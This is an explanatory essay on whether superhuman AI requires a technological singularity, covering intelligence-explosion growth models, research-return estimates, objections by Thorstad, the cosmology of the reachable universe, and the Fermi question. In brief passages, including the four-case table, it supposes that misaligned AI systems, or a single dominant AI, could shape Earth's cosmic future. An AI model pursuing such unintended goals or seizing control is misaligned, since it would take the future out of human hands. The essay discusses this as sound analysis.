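# Does superhuman intelligence require a singularity, and could aliens or other agents decide the fate of the reachable universe?

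## What is meant by a singularity and by the fate of the lightcone

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that past trends cannot predict it, usually because machines more intelligent than people have taken over invention. In physics, the future light cone of an event includes every place and time that the event could still affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. People who write about the very long run use "the fate of the lightcone" when they ask whose purposes will shape the part of the universe within Earth's reach.

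The two subjects are connected because whatever sets out from Earth is likely to be some kind of machine, and the way machine intelligence arrives may determine whose machine it is. A spacecraft that crosses between groups of galaxies must survive for millions of years, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, thinks would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Aliens may also have set out already.

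### Several meanings of one word

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) traced the word to a 1950s conversation in which, as Stanislaw Ulam recalled, John von Neumann said that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress at a faster pace. Later writers used the word for at least three different claims. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other, but the strong ones mostly conflict.

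The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of *accelerating change*. The core claim is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lives. In the strong form, this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. On this view, artificial intelligence is one more technology that follows the curve. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045.

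Vinge used "singularity" differently, to mean a point past which prediction fails. Once technology produces minds better than human ones, he argued, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared this change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster, and he expected the next step to be as large. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In the strong form of this view, the future after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since you would have to play as well as it does to know where it will move.

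That seems too strong. A spectator who cannot guess a single move of a grandmaster can still predict who will win. Vinge did not stick to it either, since he argues at some length in the same paper about what competition between developers would lead to. Some limits, such as the speed of light, also hold for any mind, however clever. Without such limits, it would make no sense to discuss what superhuman machines could do in space.

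The third meaning is the *intelligence explosion*, which comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, he calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

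Good's argument shows that improvement can continue without people, but not how large each step will be or how long it will take. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like the fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is below one, the process dies out. (At one half, a single improvement leads to just one more in total.) It therefore helps to distinguish "recursive self-improvement", the repeated use of AI systems to build better AI systems, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by that loop. The loop could run slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides it into software, chip technology and chip production, and notes that the time lags are shortest in software and longest in chip production, which requires building new factories.

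An example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post shows how the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On Vinge's strong view nobody can make that forecast, while on the strong explosion view the growth it predicts is far too slow, because by then the designers think at the speed of transistors.

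Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for the finite date at which some growth curves reach infinity. If a quantity doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250 and so on, it will double infinitely many times within 2,000 years. Below, "singular growth" means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ordinary exponential growth never does, because its doublings all take equally long. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a singular growth curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine noted that von Foerster did not really believe it. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), actual growth began to fall behind the curve around 1993.

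Almost nobody expects population or machine intelligence to actually become infinite. In Yudkowsky's account, the intelligence explosion continues until it hits physical limits. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", which, taken literally, is not singular growth, because an exponential stays finite at every date. An infinity in a growth model is better read as a sign that the model must fail before the date of the infinity. What happens when it fails is an open question, and growth may already be very fast by then.

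### Before or after

*Human-level AI* is a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. *Superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all such work. Both definitions depend only on what a system can do, so a superintelligence would qualify whether it took two centuries or a weekend to develop.

How fast a machine thinks is a separate matter. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weakly superhuman", and reserves "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind, even greatly sped up, might never arrive at a single human insight. He also allows for routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI, such as computer networks, close links between people and computers, and changes to human biology.

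By Vinge's definition, superhuman intelligence trivially requires a singularity, because for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The alternative he sketches is a world in which hardware levels off and no machine ever wakes up. He does not consider superhuman machines arriving in a world that keeps changing at roughly its usual pace. The question is only worth arguing about if the definition of a singularity does not include superintelligence. We can instead define a singularity as a period of technological growth so fast that it breaks with all earlier trends. An intelligence explosion is one possible cause.

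On that meaning the question splits in two, which is easy to miss because the classic texts put events in different orders. The first question is whether a singularity must come before superintelligence. In the strong claim that Yudkowsky describes, the runaway comes first and produces superintelligence. Someone who answers no thinks that human researchers, with increasingly good tools, could get from human-level AI to superintelligence by ordinary steps. The second question is whether superintelligence must lead to a singularity. In Good's paper the ultraintelligent machine already exists when the argument begins, and the explosion follows from it. Someone who answers no to this question thinks that slow experiments, scarce materials and construction time would hold growth down, however good the designers are.

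The two questions can have different answers. People might build a superintelligence gradually over many decades, and it might then set off a singularity. Or a burst of progress in software might produce superintelligence within months, but building the power stations it needs might then take years. So evidence about how fast AI research can speed itself up bears mainly on what comes before superintelligence, and is weaker evidence about the economy afterwards.

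### How much is within reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which limits the galaxies that light sent today can ever reach. Without expansion, the future light cone would widen forever, and a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. Ord uses the standard cosmological model, in which distances between unbound galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light still covers one light year per year, but as space stretches, each light year is a smaller fraction of the distance to the next galaxy. Measured in today's distances, light sent now covers one light year in the first year, half a light year per year once distances have doubled, a quarter once they have doubled again, and so on. This rate falls fast enough that the total distance is finite.

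The limit is the integral of c/a(t) from now to infinity, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. If distances doubled every 12 billion years starting now, the limit would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The full calculation gives 16.5 billion, a little less because space is now expanding faster than its long-run rate.

Ord calls that sphere, which is centred on Earth and has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, the "affectable universe". This discussion calls it the *reachable universe* because it contains everything that a signal or probe sent from Earth now could ever reach. It holds about 20 billion galaxies (Ord estimates 17.5 billion and rounds up because galaxy counts are uncertain), with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years and some 400 billion galaxies,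 so less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can currently observe are within our reach.

The sphere is shrinking. Each year about three galaxies slip out of reach for good, roughly one part in 5 billion of the volume. These are the proportional losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
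| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

The Local Group is the set of 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together against the expansion of the universe. By the same arithmetic, a delay of a thousand years shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in 5 million. Whether superintelligence arrives in one decade or over ten centuries therefore makes almost no difference to how much of the universe can be reached. It could affect the outcome only by changing who goes, or whether anyone does.

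Speed matters far more than the starting date. A probe that averages a tenth of the speed of light gets only a tenth as far as light would, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter. Settlers who travel more than 8.2 billion light years, half the full radius, can never return or send a message home, even at the speed of light.

The same geometry determines how close other civilisations must be to matter to us. One that sets out at the same cosmic time as us can affect Earth only if it lies within 16.5 billion light years. It can reach at least one galaxy that we could also reach if it lies within twice that distance, about 33 billion light years. A civilisation that set out billions of years ago could have started farther away, because more of the universe was reachable then.

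All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, behaves as the standard model describes. Ord reports that measurements agreed with the model to within about 10 percent when he wrote, and that moderate departures from it would still leave a finite limit, but that there would be no limit if the acceleration stopped altogether. Even then, he points out, no civilisation could count on having endless space to itself, because in a large enough universe it would eventually meet others on every side.

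### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked the best-known question about aliens over lunch at Los Alamos, most probably in the summer of 1950. In the 1980s, Eric Jones reconstructed the conversation in *Where Is Everybody?* from letters by Fermi's three companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Konopinski recalled the question as "But where is everybody?" and York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?", but all three had understood at once that Fermi meant extraterrestrials. (The date rests largely on a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers, which Konopinski remembered as recent at the time.) York also recalled Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, life and technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Michael Hart made the puzzle a formal argument in 1975. He argued that a civilisation capable of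 interstellar travel would fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, yet we see no settlers. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argues that Hart deserves the credit and that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Milan Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the problem can be real regardless of who named it.

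### Four combinations

The aliens that matter for the fate of the reachable universe are *expanding civilisations*, biological or machine, that spread between stars or galaxies and keep what they settle. There may be none in range, perhaps because of a Great Filter, which is whatever makes it very improbable that dead matter develops into an expanding civilisation. Agents from Earth need not be human or do what humans want. They include misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. The table covers only cases where something from Earth eventually sets out.

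| | No other expanding civilisations in range | Other expanding civilisations in range |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Whoever controls the first superintelligent systems, or the systems themselves if misaligned, could shape all of it. | Those same few agents from Earth share it with others, or contest it. |
| **No singularity** | Many generations on Earth have time to decide what sets out, and lose almost nothing by waiting. | Earth's descendants get what others have not already taken, and slow probes would leave them little. |

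## The case that human-level AI leads to a singularity

I. J. Good made his argument in a few sentences, and at that speed it is hard to tell where someone who doubts it should object. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke it into premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that is smarter than any human.
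3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His timescales are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Each premise also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation or active prevention is most likely to stop the process.

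Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Whether the resulting system would be conscious doesn't matter here, because Chalmers judges intelligence only by what a system does. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

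The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more accurate simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did when Chalmers wrote.

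The remaining step, to superintelligence, is Good's loop. Chalmers treats it as a mathematical induction, in which each generation of AI designs a smarter one. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 steps would multiply intelligence by 100. Chalmers says the argument's "most crucial assumption" is the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

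The thesis could easily be false. Suppose a 10 percent gain makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The loop never stops, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers answers that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results, and compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This argument is weaker than it looks because it shows how much designers differ on the same problem, whereas diminishing returns come from the problem getting harder after each success. He has a better fallback, which is that the thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system and for enough steps to reach superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the wider hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

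### Putting dates on the steps

The induction does not specify how long each step takes. If each of those 49 steps took a year, superintelligence would arrive after half a century of steady 10 percent growth, which is too slow to count as a singularity. Chalmers therefore assumes that machines smarter than people will also run on much faster hardware than brains do.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed how computer speed alone could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of designing them. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without any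 rise in intelligence, and vice versa. If each generation were also 10 percent smarter than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. In practice, as Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers and more and more money. A more general model lets the difficulty vary:

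dA/dt = k·A^r

A measures the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r. If r is 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but the percentage rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A does, and the growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time.

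If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵ for r = 0.8 and A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵ for r = 1.2, with t in years. In the second formula, the denominator falls to zero at year five, so A grows without bound as that date approaches.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
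| 4.9 years | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are too close to distinguish with a noisy measurement, but by year four the largest is more than 150 times the smallest. An exponent r above 1 doesn't guarantee a quick explosion. With this starting point, the model reaches infinity after 1/(r − 1) years, which is a century when r = 1.01. Solomonoff's model is the case r = 2, because each doubling of speed doubles the percentage growth rate.

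### Where the exponent comes from

When AI does AI research, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce, which is new. A feedback loop alone proves little. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and this did not lead to runaway progress.

Economists already had a model of how a research workforce turns into progress. It comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory research drives technology, but ideas become harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep growing. Ord gives its central equation as:

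dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A now stands for the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects researchers getting in each other's way, so that twice as many of them produce less than twice as much. The exponent β, which is above zero, reflects ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past to better technology supporting a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

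People take decades to raise and train, but a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a computer free. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The AI workforce is then L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the factor multiplying the power of A is constant, so the equation has the same form as the power law above, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore singular whenever λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8, which is too low for a singularity. To get Solomonoff's exponent of 2, λ must be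 1 and β must be 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find.

In this version A measures efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes, and Ord says that strictly this is not a model of an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the model can instead overstate progress. If only the amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers, which is implausible. The paper therefore tracks capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) separately from efficiency. Which view is right depends on how good the first automated researchers are. If they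 match the best people, extra copies are a real gain and Ord's lower bound is reasonable, but if they are merely competent, the simple model overstates what adding more of them can achieve.

### What the estimates say

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency in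 the model becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is a factor of two.

To find out whether real software is above or below 1, they estimate how many times its efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. They also call this number r, but it is different from the exponent above, so "return on research" is a less confusing name. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, the exponent equals 2 − 1/(return on research).

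The simplest estimates of the return divide one growth rate by another. For example, across algorithms of all kinds, the median efficiency gain on large datasets was about 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise treating with particular caution. The other figures come from more careful work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI.

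| Field | Estimated return on research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where a return of 1.4 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. They adjust this upwards because the vision figure covers only training efficiency, and they think that improvements made after training and entirely new abilities might each double it. Their resulting best guess is roughly 1 to 4.

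Then they cut it to about 0.5 to 2, for a reason that seems to me the weakest point in the whole case.

All of these figures come from years when computing power was growing fast. Much of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra hardware, which allowed more and larger experiments. The authors reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The authors still consider the question open.

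On a doubling scale, 1 is the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 2. The corresponding exponent runs from 0, where software improves by the same amount every year, to 1.5, where it reaches infinity. So even two researchers who think an explosion is "at least decently likely" cannot tell from the data whether the value for software is above or below 1.

Software could improve quickly even if progress eventually fizzles. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, a return of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With a return of 2, the same formula makes each doubling take 71 percent as long as the last, and modeled efficiency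 becomes infinite after about 100 days.

Software is only one of the loops that could accelerate AI progress. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative hardware research, or about five times for the chips used in AI. Those returns are well above 1, though the hardware loops run more slowly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, based on judgement rather than measurement.

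In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the technological and economic feedback loops together. Research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do delay the singularity but don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough.

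Chalmers raised a doubt about his own argument. AI might use a skill such as programming to keep improving that same skill while its ability to solve scientific or social problems lags behind, which would produce an explosion in AI without much of one in technology. The simulation suggests that other sectors need only a little automation of their own to be drawn into the explosion, although that result depends on how strongly the model connects the sectors.

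Someone who measures only one company could also miss the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It finds that when organisations share their improvements, the field can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

### How far the curve runs before it breaks

According to Ord, defenders of these models claim that singular growth could fit the real path over many orders of magnitude before some limit takes over. Human population growth is a loose precedent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Von Foerster's population curve also held for a long time before it failed.

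The exponent matters more when the limit on capability is higher. If capability in the worked example cannot rise beyond a million times its starting level, the curve with r = 1.2 reaches that limit in 4.7 years, the exponential in 13.8 and the curve with r = 0.8 in 74. If the limit is only ten times the starting level, the three take 1.8, 2.3 and 2.9 years, so the exponent makes little difference. Ord adds that the model fails earlier if the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, cannot keep shrinking towards zero.

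Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. Eth and Davidson agree, and describe humans as simply the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. They also expect that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for greater efficiency. Both arguments make a ceiling just above human level unlikely, but they give little indication of whether the room for improvement is a factor of a hundred or a billion.

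Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much AI progress such an explosion would produce before it ends. They put the chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60 percent. According to Davidson's summary of the paper, the chance of compressing more than ten years is only about 20 percent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from both hardware and software, and the explosion would have to match that with software alone.

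## The case that superhuman intelligence can come without a singularity

Superintelligence is a level of ability, while a singularity is one of the paths that might lead to it. Machines that reached that level slowly, or only through improvements made by people, would still be superintelligent.

Ordinary compound growth would be enough to produce superhuman intelligence without a singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes claims about how fast they would improve after that.

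### Slower routes

The simplest route is for human engineers to keep giving each new system more computing power, more data and better algorithms until one far exceeds the best people. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that people might build superintelligence without help from AI. Diminishing returns would slow them but need not stop them. Suppose capability grows by 30 percent a year at first, ideas get harder to find with β = 0.5 in Jones's equation, and the number of researchers stays constant. The growth rate falls every year, but capability still rises a thousandfold in about 200 years.

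The engineer Eric Drexler described a different route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these services develops new ones. Once the collection covers nearly all intellectual work, it can do what people expect of a superintelligence, though it need not contain any single agent with broad abilities and long-term goals. Drexler's model doesn't need an agent that rewrites itself, but he still expects AI to automate AI research. That could speed up progress a great deal, depending on the returns to research.

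People could also run millions of human-level systems and let them coordinate freely, so that together they simulate a superintelligence, as Salib suggests. No individual system would have to become smarter. It is unclear whether quantity can replace quality in this way. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) debated this with a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum after posting *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper he wrote with Tom Davidson. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented AI researcher. Each copy would be just as talented, whereas a company that hires ever more engineers has to accept weaker ones. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain. The commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that five chatbots don't produce ideas five times as good as one does.

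Both are partly right, because copies help most when the work divides into many separate experiments and least when nobody on the team can solve the problem. But this route isn't reliably slow, because if adding copies does increase capability, those copies are also the workforce that drives an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad first argues that growth like this is rare and tends not to last, so he gives the claim a low prior probability and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. His demand for strong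 evidence seems fair, but the claim that capability will rise tenfold needs much less evidence than the claim that it will rise a millionfold.

Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish have already been caught. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. Using machines as researchers wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

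That is true, but models of an explosion already allow for diminishing returns, and the chip figures are not evidence that diminishing returns would stop an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. This return is in line with Davidson's estimate for AI chips, though it leaves out the money and time needed to build chip factories.

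Those delays are part of the bottleneck objection, the most convincing of the five. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, so the whole process runs only ten times faster. A research project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for a training run would still take a month, however fast the thinkers became. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, and it is hard to see how anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

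Judging which changes are improvements may be another bottleneck. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate endless candidate changes to itself without being able to tell which ones make it better. Programs that learn a game by playing themselves avoid this problem because the rules determine who wins, and in mathematics a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. Broad self-improvement has no comparable check, so the evaluator may itself have to improve, and a system that grades its own work could mistake agreeing with itself for being right. How much this slows progress depends on how much of AI research has results that a program can check.

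Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. Packing more transistors into a chip means pushing more energy through it, and the chip overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Moore's law is therefore unlikely to continue, but we can't infer from this how far better software could go on existing chips, or what other kinds of hardware might do.

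The last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

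Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends largely on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that Elo ratings, which measure skill at chess, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points means about 100 to 1, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given player. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published one in 2025, based on the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster, but warns that even an infinite score would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in the test.

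Taking a logarithm also doesn't turn singular growth into ordinary growth, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too. The objection is stronger against an explosion that stops at a finite level. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of intelligence, a millionfold increase in computing power adds only about 20 times that amount.

### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

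Thorstad also examines the main arguments for rapid growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Even if small differences in ability had large effects then, they might not after dozens of rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers would accept replacing "intelligence" with "design ability", but then Turing's machines are a poor example, because it is not obvious that they could design anything.

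Bostrom's argument uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled design effort, and *recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and I reaches a singularity, becoming infinite in a finite time.

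Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve. Developers might quickly tidy up the first computer simulation of a brain, have an AI read the whole Library of Congress, or run an AI on better hardware. Thorstad finds it plausible that these would produce short bursts of progress, but sees no reason why any of them should continue until superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be all that is missing. This is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

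Bostrom makes recalcitrance fall in inverse proportion to intelligence by supposing that capability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit gained, not per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about two million times as many units as one in 1971, so the effort per unit had fallen more than 100,000-fold. If chip capacity measured intelligence, Bostrom's model would still give singular growth, with an exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore rests mostly on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

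### A smaller explosion

Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by making weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. But it argues that recursive self-improvement could plausibly change the abilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, in ways that matter for safety within a short time. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weak version nearly as worrying for safety and much better supported. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning.

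Retreating to the weak version concedes much of the case that superhuman intelligence doesn't need a singularity. A burst of progress that made AI several times more capable within a year could be dangerous, and could make AI surpass the best humans, without breaking with every earlier trend in technology.

Thorstad notes that when superintelligence emerges slowly, rival projects have more time to compete and the public has more time to react, so a single AI is less likely to dominate the world. More parties might then influence what leaves Earth.

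### Feedback comes in rounds

The power-law model treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help develop its successor. Ord compares this delay to the one in feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI, a step may last months or years.

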